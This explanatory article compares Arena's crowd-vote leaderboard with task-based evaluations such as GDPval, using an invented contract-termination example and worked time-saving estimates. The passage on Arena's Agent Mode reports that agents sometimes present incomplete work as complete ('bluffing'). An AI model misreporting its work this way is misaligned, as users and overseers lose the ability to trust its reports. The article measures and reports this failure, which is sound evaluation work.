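# Judging language model outputs for professional work: task-based evaluation and crowd-preference rankings

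## The job, the output and two ways of judging it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text, code and other files in response to written instructions. People now use these models for professional work, such as drafting a legal memo or changing a company's software, and anyone choosing between models needs a way to judge their output. A pleasant answer can still be unfit for the job. For example, it might be based on the wrong version of a document or be three times longer than its reader will tolerate.

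Two kinds of evaluation deal with this differently. A preference platform shows people two answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and ranks models by their votes. The best known is Arena, a public website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. Task-based evaluation checks the output against the requirements of a specified job, using experts, a list of criteria or a test of whether the output works. Critics of preference platforms say the votes mix up an answer's general appeal with its fitness for a particular task. In task-based evaluation, somebody has to decide what the requirements are and may decide badly.

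### An invented example: ending a supplier contract

In an invented example, a company lawyer asks a model for a one-page note to a sales director who wants to know whether and how the company can end a supplier contract early. The lawyer attaches the contract, which allows early termination on 90 days' notice by registered post, and a later amendment, which cuts the notice period to 60 days and changes nothing else in the clause.

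The lawyer's instructions, the two documents, the intended reader and the one-page limit form the brief. The note is the deliverable, the finished work that the brief requires.

Output A is friendly and well formatted, but it is three pages long and gives the notice period as 90 days because the model missed the amendment. Output B is plain and short. It correctly gives the notice period as 60 days but leaves out the requirement to use registered post.

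Somebody who reads quickly and doesn't open the attachments may well pick A, while somebody who checks the dates will probably pick B. The lawyer can't send either one, because both would mislead the director. A overstates the notice period by a month, so the company may pay the supplier for 30 days it did not need. If the director relies on B, they may give notice by email and learn afterwards that it had no effect.

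### Task fitness and general helpfulness

Task fitness is how well an output meets the requirements of one brief. It has four components:

- Usability is whether somebody can put the output to its purpose as delivered, or after repairs that cost less than doing the work afresh.
- Informational sufficiency is whether the output gives its intended reader the correct information for the next step, without burying or distorting it.
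- Stylistic fit is whether length, tone, structure and format suit the reader, the type of document and the organisation's conventions.
- A domain constraint is a legal, safety, technical or professional requirement whose breach makes the output unacceptable, whatever its other merits.

An output can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another. Output B's style suits its reader, but it leaves out needed information. Its usability depends on who receives it. A lawyer who spots the gap can fix the note by adding one sentence, but a sales director has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. Output A needs more work because the lawyer has to correct the notice period wherever it appears and then cut two pages.

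General helpfulness is how well an answer serves or pleases readers on average, across all kinds of prompts. It is sensible to measure, particularly for a company whose product serves millions of people with unrelated questions. Arena's founders openly aimed for something close to it. In *Chatbot Arena*, presented at a conference in 2024, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric".

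Satisfaction and fitness overlap a good deal, since most people are less satisfied with an answer once they see that it is wrong. In a demonstration by Chiang and colleagues, an imaginary voter who can tell which answer is correct rejects one for a wrong interpretation and prefers the other as correct and well organised. The two measures diverge when the voter cannot tell or does not check which answer is correct, and also when the brief contains a requirement that most people choosing between chatbot answers would not care about, such as fitting a note on one page.

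### A vote on Arena, from prompt to reveal

Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* (2026) describes a procedure that takes a visitor a minute or two. The visitor types a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models without their names. The visitor can ask the same two models follow-up questions before voting for one. After the vote, the site reveals the names and draws new models for the next response.

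Hiding the models' names keeps a voter's opinion of a company out of the choice. Under Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards the rankings. Visitors can also choose two named models to compare, or talk to a single one, but neither affects a model's position. The site has also accepted verdicts other than a preference for one answer. *Human level representation?*, a discussion thread on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mentions buttons for a tie and for "Both are bad", the second of which would be right for the lawyer with outputs A and B.

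Arena's *How It Works* tells voters to decide "which answer best fits your needs". This is a strength of the platform, because the voter wrote the prompt and nobody is better placed to know what they wanted. However, Arena does not ask for a reason or check the choice against anything, so the vote does not show what those needs were.

Arena's policy, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires at least one model in every battle to be publicly available and at least 20% of battles to be between two public models. Arena uses the votes to calculate Bradley-Terry scores, which are fitted so that the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one will beat the other. A new model joins the public ranking once its score has settled, which takes at least 1,000 votes. Developers may enter unreleased models, including several variants of the same model, under codenames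 and receive those results privately.

Anyone may vote. Arena's FAQ describes its voters as enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, and presents this range as a strength because good evaluation should reflect more than expert opinion. Arena also advises visitors to keep sensitive information out of their prompts, because it may share conversations with researchers and model developers after removing identifying details. This advice is reasonable, but it probably reduces the number of prompts that include confidential work documents. A company lawyer who follows it will not upload a supplier contract to have it reconciled with another document. The lawyer might instead ask a general question about notice periods, which is a much easier task.

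### A task-based evaluation, from brief to grade

Most of the work in a task-based evaluation happens before any model is run. Someone who knows the job writes the brief and gathers the source material, which may be real, invented or real with the names changed. That person or a colleague then specifies what an acceptable deliverable must contain, often as a rubric, a list of explicit criteria that may carry different weights. For code, the specification may be a set of automatic tests that the program must pass. Some evaluations compare the model's output with a human professional's version of the deliverable.

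For the termination note, a short rubric might have four criteria:

- The note gives the notice period as 60 days.
- It tells the director to send the notice by registered post.
- It fits on one page.
- A sales director could act on it without asking what a term means.

Every model under test then receives the same brief and documents. A grader compares each output with the criteria, ideally without knowing which model produced it. The grader may be a practising lawyer or another language model, called an automated judge. The evaluator combines the grades from many tasks into a score for each model.

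Output B meets three of the four criteria. Output A fails at least two, the notice period and the length. If each criterion is worth one point, B scores 75%, which seems good even though the note could leave the company with an invalid termination. An evaluator who treats the first two criteria as compulsory would fail both outputs. A reader who sees only the final percentage can't tell which scheme the evaluator chose.

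A rubric also misses whatever its author overlooks. If the lawyer who wrote this one had forgotten about the registered post, output B would have earned full marks, and so would every later model that made the same omission. In a crowd vote, thousands of people are unlikely to share one lawyer's lapse, but most of them have no particular reason to look for the registered post.

### From a student project to a company

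Arena opened on 24 April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. By the founders' 2024 presentation, it had collected more than 1.5 million votes on over 100 models. In April 2025 Arena reported totals of more than 3 million votes and 400 public models, along with over 300 tests of unreleased models. The project became a company that spring and raised $100 million in May.

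Arena makes its money by selling evaluations. In September 2025 it launched a paid service, AI Evaluations, for businesses and AI laboratories. Customers receive results from Arena's users and samples of the underlying feedback, which they can use to verify the results, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Some of the companies in Arena's public ranking are therefore also potential customers. Buyers who read the ranking should know this, though it does not show that the ranking favours those companies, and Arena publishes its ranking code and part of its data for outsiders to check.

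The company took its present name on 28 January 2026. Its chief executive, Angelopoulos, reported in *$100M in eight months* that by 29 June the platform had passed 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, and had more than 10 million visitors a month. That is roughly one vote for every eight or nine conversations, so most conversations end without a vote. Angelopoulos also announced an annualized revenue run rate of $100 million, which projects recent income over a full year. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that customers pay according to use, so the income is not recurring in the way that subscriptions are.

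Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and at $3.1 billion in October, when it raised a further $200 million, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

### Tests built from professional work

Earlier tests of language models mostly resembled school exams, with short questions and an answer key. In 2025, developers and independent testers began to build evaluations from paid work. OpenAI released SWE-Lancer in February, with more than 1,400 freelance software jobs and their prices. In May it released HealthBench, for which physicians wrote the grading criteria, and in September GDPval, a set of deliverables from 44 occupations. In October the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published the Remote Labor Index, in which graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's version of a freelance project.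 The testing firm Artificial Analysis has since run its own knowledge-work tests.

Arena moved in the same direction. It already let readers filter its rankings by profession, using votes on prompts related to each one, and in July 2026 it added a ranking for factual accuracy. The larger change was Agent Mode, which opened on 4 June according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). A user gives a single model a whole job, with files if necessary, and the model plans the work, searches the web, runs commands and writes documents. In one early week Arena (2026) counted 160,480 tasks, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 9.1% creating documents, and users downloaded files from their workspaces more than 50,000 times.

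Agent Mode gives users no second answer to compare, so Arena scores models differently there. It assigns models to sessions at random, and since November it has given equal weight to four signals from each session (Arena, 2026): how often users confirm that a task is complete, whether their praise outnumbers their complaints, whether the model's next attempt satisfies a user who has corrected it, and how quickly the model recovers from its own failed commands.

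These signals are much closer to the job than a choice between two chat answers. People bring their own work, often over long sessions, and some of them leave with a file they presumably mean to use. But nobody writes the requirements down beforehand, and three of the four signals depend on what the user notices. Arena found that agents occasionally present incomplete work as complete, which it calls bluffing, and since October it has ranked models on that failure in a separate Alignment Index. Output B omits something but does not bluff. A sales director who asked for the note directly, received B and confirmed that the task was done would add a success to the model's record, and would learn about the registered post only when the supplier rejected the notice.

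## What a blind vote records and how votes become a score

Agent Mode has its own scoring, but Arena's chat rankings are still based on battles. Each battle records only that one person preferred one answer to another on one prompt. The Bradley-Terry model turns millions of these choices into a single score for each language model.

### From votes to a score

If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that A wins a battle between them is

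P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

If two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. If A leads by 5 points, the exponent is −5/400, ten to that power is about 0.97, and A's chance is 1/1.97, or about 51%. If A leads by 100 points, its chance is 1/1.56, or about 64%, so the other model should still win more than a third of their battles.

Only differences between scores matter. Adding 200 points to every model's score would not change any prediction, so Arena has to fix the scale somewhere, and it did so by giving one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, a score of 1,114 (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*). A score of 1,400 therefore does not correspond to any share of tasks done properly.

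Arena's software finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. These scores can be used to compare models that were never paired, so Arena can rank hundreds of models without staging every possible pairing. For example, if A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, the two 100-point gaps add up to 200, and the formula predicts that A will beat C in 76% of battles.

The shortcut is less accurate for closely related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B, a smaller model from the same generation, in 64.7% of the votes that had a winner, while their results against other models implied only 60.3%. One explanation from choice theory is that when two options are nearly identical, people choose based on the few details that differ. Correcting for this barely changes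 the order of the leaderboard, and it matters mainly to someone deciding whether to replace one version of a model with the next.

Because the scores are uncertain, Arena publishes a rank spread alongside each model's position. The spread runs from the best to the worst position that the models' confidence intervals allow, and Arena treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. Huang and colleagues found that removing 0.003% of the votes was enough to change which model ranked first. They searched for the most influential votes, so losing the same number at random would be much less likely to have this effect. Still, a lead of a few points is not a good reason to choose a model for a job.

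### What the score leaves out

Suppose two voters compare the two notes on ending a supplier contract in a battle. One picks output B because it gives the right notice period, and the other picks it because they dislike output A's formatting. Each vote gives B's model one win. A vote from someone who barely prefers B also counts as much as a vote from someone who finds A useless.

Correctness clearly influences votes, but so do other things. *Who Defines "Best"?* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,143 mathematical battles from Arena in which two language models, acting as graders, agreed about which answers were correct. In 23% of the battles, one answer was right and the other wrong, and voters chose the right one 74% of the time. Their mistakes included problems with discount rates and taxes, where a wrong answer can look right unless the reader redoes the calculation. In another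 67% of the battles, both answers were right, but voters picked a winner in 56% of those. They may have had good reasons, such as a clearer explanation, but the score does not separate those reasons from correctness. Some votes probably have no reason at all. The same data contained more than 1,000 prompts that were only greetings, such as "hi there", and voters picked a winner in 79% of them.

The score also doesn't show whether either answer was acceptable. In the fitting method that Huang and colleagues describe, a win or loss counts as two matches with the same result, and a tie counts as one win and one loss, which pulls the two models' scores together. They describe no separate outcome for a "both are bad" vote. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) calculated their own ratings from Arena's public records and gave each side half a win for a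 "both are bad" vote, as they did for an ordinary tie.

Under that rule, two notes that no lawyer could send affect the scores in the same way as two excellent ones. Dropping the rejected pairs would not help, because they would then have no effect on the scores. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a version of Arena's data prepared for researchers, instead codes a joint rejection as zero, the same as a loss. This preserves the information, but the Bradley-Terry model cannot represent a match with two losers.

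Some voters can no longer reject both outputs. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since March 2026 Arena has turned 10% of its single-model chats into battles between two randomly chosen models, and in May it began counting the votes from these battles. It counts only votes for A or B and leaves out battles that users skip. A lawyer shown outputs A and B this way could only vote for the less bad note or skip the battle.

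### How the mix of prompts picks the winner

Even if every voter judged perfectly, the overall score would depend on what people happened to ask. Imagine that models X and Y meet in many battles without ties. Casual questions make up 90% of the prompts, and X wins 55% of those. Contract work makes up the other 10%, and X wins only 30% of it. X's overall share is

0.90 × 55% + 0.10 × 30% = 49.5% + 3% = 52.5%

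X finishes about 17 points ahead of Y on Arena's scale, but on contracts alone Y would lead by about 147 points. If contracts made up 20% of the prompts, the two models would tie, and at 50% Y would win 57.5% of the battles. Only the mix of prompts changes between these cases, while the models and the voters' preferences stay the same. A law firm that picked X for its higher overall score would have the wrong model for most of its work.

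Arena's actual mix of prompts is also uneven. Jung and colleagues sorted 135,634 votes from April to July 2025 by topic and found that about 30% of the prompts were about software and programming. Rankings in many topics closely followed the overall ranking. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, where 1 would mean an identical order, but only 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight models from Anthropic's Claude family was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for data processing. Jung and colleagues used a language model to explain those wins, and its explanation was that the Claude models handled structured data precisely. The change in ranking comes directly from the votes, but the explanation is only a guess at the voters' reasons.

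Since July 2025, Arena has given less weight to battles that involve frequently shown models. According to Arena's policy, this keeps the scores unbiased however often it shows each model. That may well be true for the prompts Arena receives, but the adjustment does not make those prompts resemble a law firm's work. Arena also limits how many copies of a very common prompt it counts, which should reduce the influence of favourites such as asking how many r's are in "strawberry".

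The mix of prompts can change while the models stay the same. Arena reported that the battles it creates from single-model chats contain longer and harder prompts, with more coding, and warned that adding them might shift scores slightly. The addition probably brings the ranking closer to professional work, but a small rise in a model's score in the month they were added is weak evidence that the model got better.

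### Leaderboards weighted by the user's own tasks

One remedy is to let users set the mix of prompts. Jung and colleagues built an interface that arranges Arena's prompts in a tree of 8 broad topics, 53 narrower ones and 400 small clusters. Users select the relevant branches, weight each one and see how the ranking changes. They can also read the prompts in a category to check what it covers, since "legal" might mean contract review or a student's question about a famous trial.

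In the example of X and Y, a firm that spends half its time on contracts would give them a weight of 50% and rank Y first. The votes stay the same, but the weights reflect the firm's priorities instead of those of Arena's visitors. Arena has accepted part of this argument when ranking agents. In August 2026 it declared a single leaderboard based only on performance "no longer sufficient" and added task categories and costs. Its filters by profession already did something similar for chat.

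Jung and colleagues tried their interface with ten people, including AI engineers, a credit analyst, a security consultant and an operations planner at a manufacturer. The interviews suggested that the interface made the rankings more transparent and helped people think about their own needs. The study did not test whether anyone later chose a better model.

Narrower slices also contain fewer votes. If the 135,634 votes were spread evenly over 400 clusters, each would have about 340. With 53 models and two in each battle, a typical model would appear about 13 times per cluster, which is far too few to tell close competitors apart. A user can combine clusters, but then the slice again includes work that they don't do.

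One way to deal with the shortage is to predict people's preferences from past votes. Prompt-to-Leaderboard is a method that ranks models for individual prompts (Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* describes a collection that includes its votes). Arena's Max, released in February 2026, uses past votes to send each prompt to the model it rates most capable of answering it. Arena says Max draws on more than five million votes. In July Arena added AutoEvals, which score models with reward models, programs that learn from millions of past votes which answers people tend to prefer. These scores are available before a new model has collected many votes.

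All of these methods change which prompts count or how quickly a score is available, but they still use the voter's preference as the standard. If most people who vote on contract questions overlook a missing instruction about registered post, giving contracts more weight will increase the effect of that oversight on the score. Weighting also can't add the client documents that lawyers keep off the site.

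### The same models, judged more harshly

Chen and colleagues studied whether voters' standards change over time. They took 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were versions that their developers did not update, and compared votes on the same pair of models at different dates. Since the models stayed the same, any change in the votes had to come from the voters, their prompts or the platform.

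"Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% over the whole period, and their share for the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. For 14 pairs that met often in both 2023 and 2024, the share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%, with an increase in every pair. Harder prompts did not seem to explain this. After Chen and colleagues adjusted for language, subject and several measures of difficulty, the rise was still 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was 1.30.

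The arrival of fussier voters did not fully explain the rise. Among voters whom the researchers could track for at least a month, the rise was 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher on their first recorded vote. The researchers tracked voters by network address, so some "voters" may have been several people in one office. The records also contain no prompt text, so the adjustments may have missed changes in the questions.

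Chen and colleagues think people's expectations rose as AI improved, and the platform-wide figures fit that account. A typical model from August 2024 would have scored about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, yet voters rejected both answers in 19.4% of battles at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end. The data cannot show whether voters wanted more from an answer or had become better at spotting its faults.

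From January to August 2024, "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month, but the stronger model's share of the votes that had a winner stayed flat. The estimated trend in that share was 0.00 points a month, with a margin of error of at most about two points in either direction over the whole period. The share had fallen in the first months of the study, when there were fewer votes and few models. The 2024 figures are good evidence for Arena's method, because voters became much harder to satisfy and still picked the stronger model about as often. That is some reason to trust the votes to show which of two models people prefer.

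The same result limits what a buyer can learn from the ranking. A model can keep its position while more of its answers fall below what users will accept, and the top model may be only the best of several that fail at a job. Chen and colleagues suggest asking voters in every battle which answer they prefer and whether each is acceptable. The lawyer could then prefer output B but mark both notes unacceptable. Because standards change, they also recommend judging some unchanged models alongside new ones. When they used other pairs of unchanged models to estimate the general drift and subtracted it, the average monthly rise for 18 frequently judged models fell from 1.40 points to 0.19.

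### Testing many models and publishing one score

The scores also depend on which results become public. In April 2025, the version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard was an experimental one that differed from the version the public could download. Arena said that Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

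Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta had tested 27 private variants on Arena before the release, and that Google had tested 10 in the first three months of the year. Singh and colleagues argued that a few large companies could test many variants and publish only the best score. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they disclose this in the paper.

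Publishing only the highest of several scores overstates how good a model is, even when the developer does nothing else wrong. Suppose a company tests ten identical copies of a model, and chance shifts each measured score with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 15 points too high on average. This expected error grows with the number of copies tested and shrinks as each copy receives more votes.

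Singh and colleagues tried this on Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of one of Cohere's models, Aya Vision 8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The paper also reports a simulation, but gives inconsistent results for it, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

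Arena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed by no more than chance would allow. This is correct, but the bias arises from choosing the higher of two results that differ by chance. Arena's objection to the simulation is stronger. The size of the simulated gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ, and Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that they had combined the effects of luck with those of real differences in quality. Arena argued that if one variant is truly better, a good benchmark should help its developer find it.

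In Arena's simulation, the bias from luck was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it shrank as new votes came in. A model with an 11-point lead wins about 52% of battles, which few users would notice. But in a sample leaderboard that Arena published with its code in *Arena-Rank*, 11 extra points would have lifted the eighth model to fourth.

Even with fresh votes, a developer who selects among real variants by Arena score will favour whatever Arena's voters like, which may not be what a law firm needs. Singh and colleagues tested a related effect by adding Arena data to a model's training. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a set of difficult prompts taken from Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an automated judge, so the result did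 not show what would happen with human voters. That is a fair objection to relying on the ArenaHard figure, but how little the model improved on other tasks is still a reason for caution.

Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism. It said that any developer could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants. Willison was disappointed with Arena's first public answers because they did not address the incentive to enter dozens of models and hide all but the best one.

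In September 2025, Arena began marking a score as "preliminary" if it came from anonymous testing before release, until the model had collected enough fresh votes. Fresh votes reduce the effect of luck on the score. If the chosen copy in the example receives as many votes after release as before, and Arena pools them, the expected error falls from 15 points to about 7.5. Arena also publishes a list of the models it has retired from battles, which its critics had also requested.

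By April 2026 the policy also addressed the Llama 4 problem. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* requires a developer that wants a public score for a model shortly before its general release to confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and to limit how many a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's current policy does neither, and also lets developers withdraw an unreleased model before its score has settled. Readers of the leaderboard can see that a new model's score is preliminary, but not how many other versions its developer tried first.

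## When an output is usable

A high leaderboard rank shows that people prefer a model's answers to its rivals'. The ranking doesn't measure how long a particular output takes to check and repair, which also affects whether somebody can use it.

Suppose the company lawyer would need 40 minutes to write the note on ending the supplier contract: 15 to read the contract and the amendment, and 25 to write. Checking a model's note also takes 15 minutes, because the lawyer has to read both documents to know whether the note is right. Adding output B's missing sentence takes two more, for a total of 17 minutes and a saving of 23. If correcting and cutting output A would take 30 minutes after the check, the lawyer should discard it and write a new note in 25.

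B is therefore usable for this lawyer and A is not. But asking a model for a note is worthwhile only if checking and repairing it takes less time than writing it oneself. A lawyer who could have written a note in 40 minutes but spends an hour checking a flawless one has lost 20 minutes, even though the note is usable.

Winning a comparison does not settle either point. If both notes had been good, the loser would have done the job too.

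Usability also differs from correctness. An accountant can fix a wrong tax rate in seconds if it is in one clearly labelled cell. But if the rate is typed separately into 400 formulas, the spreadsheet may be useless to someone who has to update it every year, even if it is correct.

### GDPval's comparison with human work

OpenAI's *GDPval* measures how close models come to paid professional work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose 44 occupations with high total wages and mostly digital work, including software developers and accountants, from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.

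Professionals from those occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck, engineering design or video. At least three people reviewed every task. OpenAI published 220 of the tasks, five for each occupation, and the paper's main results come from these.

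An expert in the same occupation graded each model by reading the request and the files, then comparing unlabelled deliverables from the model and the human. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Patwardhan and colleagues ran each model three times on every task and gave each result to three graders. They could not hide the source completely, because some models' outputs have recognisable patterns and Grok occasionally named itself.

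Claude Opus 4.1 did best in these 2025 results, with graders rating 47.6% of its deliverables at least as good as the human's. It did particularly well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was stronger at following instructions and calculating correctly. Newer models have since replaced both.

Like Arena's voters, GDPval's graders choose between outputs, but they work in the occupation, have the attachments and take far longer. They always compare the model's output with a human's, so the result shows how the two compare, which a Bradley-Terry score doesn't. If a client would have paid for the human's spreadsheet, an equally good one from a model is probably good enough too. This assumes that the human did the job properly and that experts can agree on which version is better. Agreement between two graders of the same output averaged only 71%, with a tie counting as halfway between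 a win and a loss.

### Why the models lost

The most common reason that outputs from Claude, Gemini and Grok lost was that they did not follow the instructions. Outputs from Gemini and Grok often lacked a promised deliverable, did not use the reference data or were in the wrong file format. Outputs from all the models sometimes contained made-up data or miscalculations.

GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then gave it more detailed instructions that required it to turn every page into an image and check for problems such as overlapping or missing text. The model inspected its work visually in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and the model's win rate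 rose by 5 percentage points.

Someone can usually remove black squares from an otherwise good report in a few minutes, but may have to rewrite one that uses the wrong data. Each report counts as one loss, so the win rate does not show how much repair the losing outputs need.

GDPval's requests are also more detailed than many real ones. In a separate experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to an average of 42% of their original length by removing details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the missing context. The researchers used an earlier version of the 220 tasks, so the scores are not comparable with the main results. Still, people who write short requests can expect fewer usable outputs than the headline figures suggest, or they can write more detailed requests and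 count the time that takes.

GDPval's tasks cover only work that somebody can do alone at a computer. Patwardhan and colleagues left out jobs that depend heavily on unwritten knowledge, personal data, proprietary software or conversations with other people. The model also cannot ask questions. A junior lawyer given the supplier contract without its amendment might ask whether anything had changed since the signing, but GDPval cannot reward a model for doing the same.

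### How much time a model saves

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time professionals would save by trying a model first. In the simplest case that includes checking, a professional gets one output, reviews it and does the whole job by hand if the output is not good enough. The expected time is

time = M + R + (1 − w) × H

Here M is the time the model takes, R is the time for review, w is the share of outputs that are good enough, and H is the time the job takes by hand. Across the 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professionals, so M was about 4.5 minutes, and its w was 39%. The expected time is therefore

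4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The professional saves about 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours and works 1.12 times as fast. Most of the 90-fold advantage disappears because the professional has to check every output and redo 61% of the jobs.

Using the model breaks even when the work it saves, w × H, equals the time spent getting and checking the output, M + R. With GPT-5's figures, this happens when the success rate w is 113.5/404, or about 28%. Below that, the professional would be quicker working alone.

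A professional could also keep asking for new outputs until one is good enough, which takes (M + R)/w on average. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the speed-up for both approaches. A figure below 1 means that using the model slows the professional down:

| Model | Win rate | One attempt, then by hand | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 | 1.06 |
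| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 | 1.39 |

Both approaches have the same break-even point, so repeated attempts increase the gain from a good model and the loss from a poor one. But the last column assumes each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. If GPT-5 always succeeded on the same 39% of tasks and always failed on the others, further attempts would only add review time. Patwardhan and colleagues think their estimate may instead understate the gain, because professionals would improve their prompts after a failure and get faster at reviewing.

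The estimate that GPT-5 saved 44 minutes on these tasks is probably also too high, because it relies on averages. Models won most often on tasks that took less than two hours, and their win rates fell as tasks got longer. A model that succeeds at a one-hour job and fails at a ten-hour job has a 50% success rate, but it has replaced only one of eleven hours of work.

Some of the inputs are uncertain too. The review time comes from graders who were comparing the model's deliverable with a human's. Checking a single output might be quicker, unless the reviewer has to sign it. A table elsewhere in the paper gives the average time for the same 220 tasks as 9.5 hours instead of 404 minutes. With that figure, GPT-5's speed-up would be about 1.24. The formula also leaves out the time a supervisor would spend reviewing a human's work, which makes the model look worse.

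### Losing outputs that are good enough

The formula also sets a very high standard for success. Patwardhan and colleagues define w as how often graders rated the model's deliverable better than the human's. The formula therefore assumes that if the two were equally good, the professional would discard the model's version and redo the job.

Another part of the paper suggests that many of the losing outputs were still usable. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human and asked other experts how serious the failure was. About 29% of the ratings were "bad", meaning unfit for use, or "catastrophic". About 3% of the failures were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. In 23% of the ratings, the second expert thought the model's output was better than the human's. The rest, nearly half, were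 acceptable but weaker than the human's version.

The following calculation is this author's, not the paper's. If a professional accepts every output except the bad and catastrophic ones, the share to redo falls from 61% to 0.61 × 0.29, or about 17.7%. The expected time becomes

4.5 + 109 + 0.177 × 404 ≈ 185 minutes

The professional now works about 2.2 times as fast. This estimate assumes that 29% of ties are unusable, the same share as for losses. If every tie were usable, the speed-up would be somewhat larger. The estimate also assumes, optimistically, that acceptable outputs need no repair. Even if every output were perfect, checking time would limit the speed-up to about 3.6 times.

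With the same model and the same review time, the speed-up is therefore 1.12 if the work has to be better than a professional's and 2.2 if it only has to be acceptable. A firm might require the higher standard for a pitch to its largest client and accept the lower one for an internal summary.

Neither figure includes the cost of catastrophic mistakes, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. If 3% of GPT-5's outputs that did not win were catastrophic, about one in 55 of all its outputs would be catastrophic. In the paper, a task costs an average of $361 to do by hand, and a review costs $86. At those prices, by this author's calculation, accepting everything except bad and catastrophic outputs saves a little over $200 per task. If reviewers missed every catastrophic output, an average loss of about $12,000 from each one would cancel the saving. An invalid termination notice on a large supplier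 contract could easily cost more. The estimate also leaves out the expensive mistakes that human professionals make.

### Newer results on the same tasks

In *Joules-to-GDP*, Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026) ran five newer models on the 220 public GDPval tasks to measure how much valuable work the models produced for the energy they used. An automated judge graded the outputs and agreed with human experts in 23 of 32 comparisons. The researchers credited an output with the full value of the professional's time if it tied with or beat the professional's version, and with nothing if it lost, even if somebody could have used it.

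GLM 5.2, the model that produced the most value, saved an average of 1.64 hours (about 98 minutes) per task, not counting the time needed to check the output. In the original GDPval study, review took 109 minutes on average, which would be more than the time saved. The comparison is rough, because Zeinali and colleagues gave more weight to occupations in larger sectors, and because some of the losing outputs would also have saved time. They tested only models they could run on their own hardware, which excluded the strongest commercial models.

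GLM 5.2 was then compared with professionals who had used AI. They took about 23% less time than professionals working alone, and GLM 5.2 matched or beat their work about half as often as it did the work of those working alone. As more professionals use AI, "as good as a professional" will become a harder standard to meet. A model's win rate could then fall even if its outputs were as usable as before.

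Artificial Analysis has its own version of the test, called GDPval-AA. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, GDPval-AA was part of the firm's main index in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 had the best result. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists GDPval-AA among its additional evaluations. The main index instead includes AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks in which models produce files.

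Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Opus 5.5 was still ahead of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 on both tests in November, although Fable 5.2 was better at many other things. Somebody who buys the most capable model for routine office documents may therefore be paying for abilities they don't need. Like Arena's scores, AA-Briefcase scores come from comparing models' outputs, so they don't show how many of a model's files a professional could use.

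### Code that a maintainer would merge

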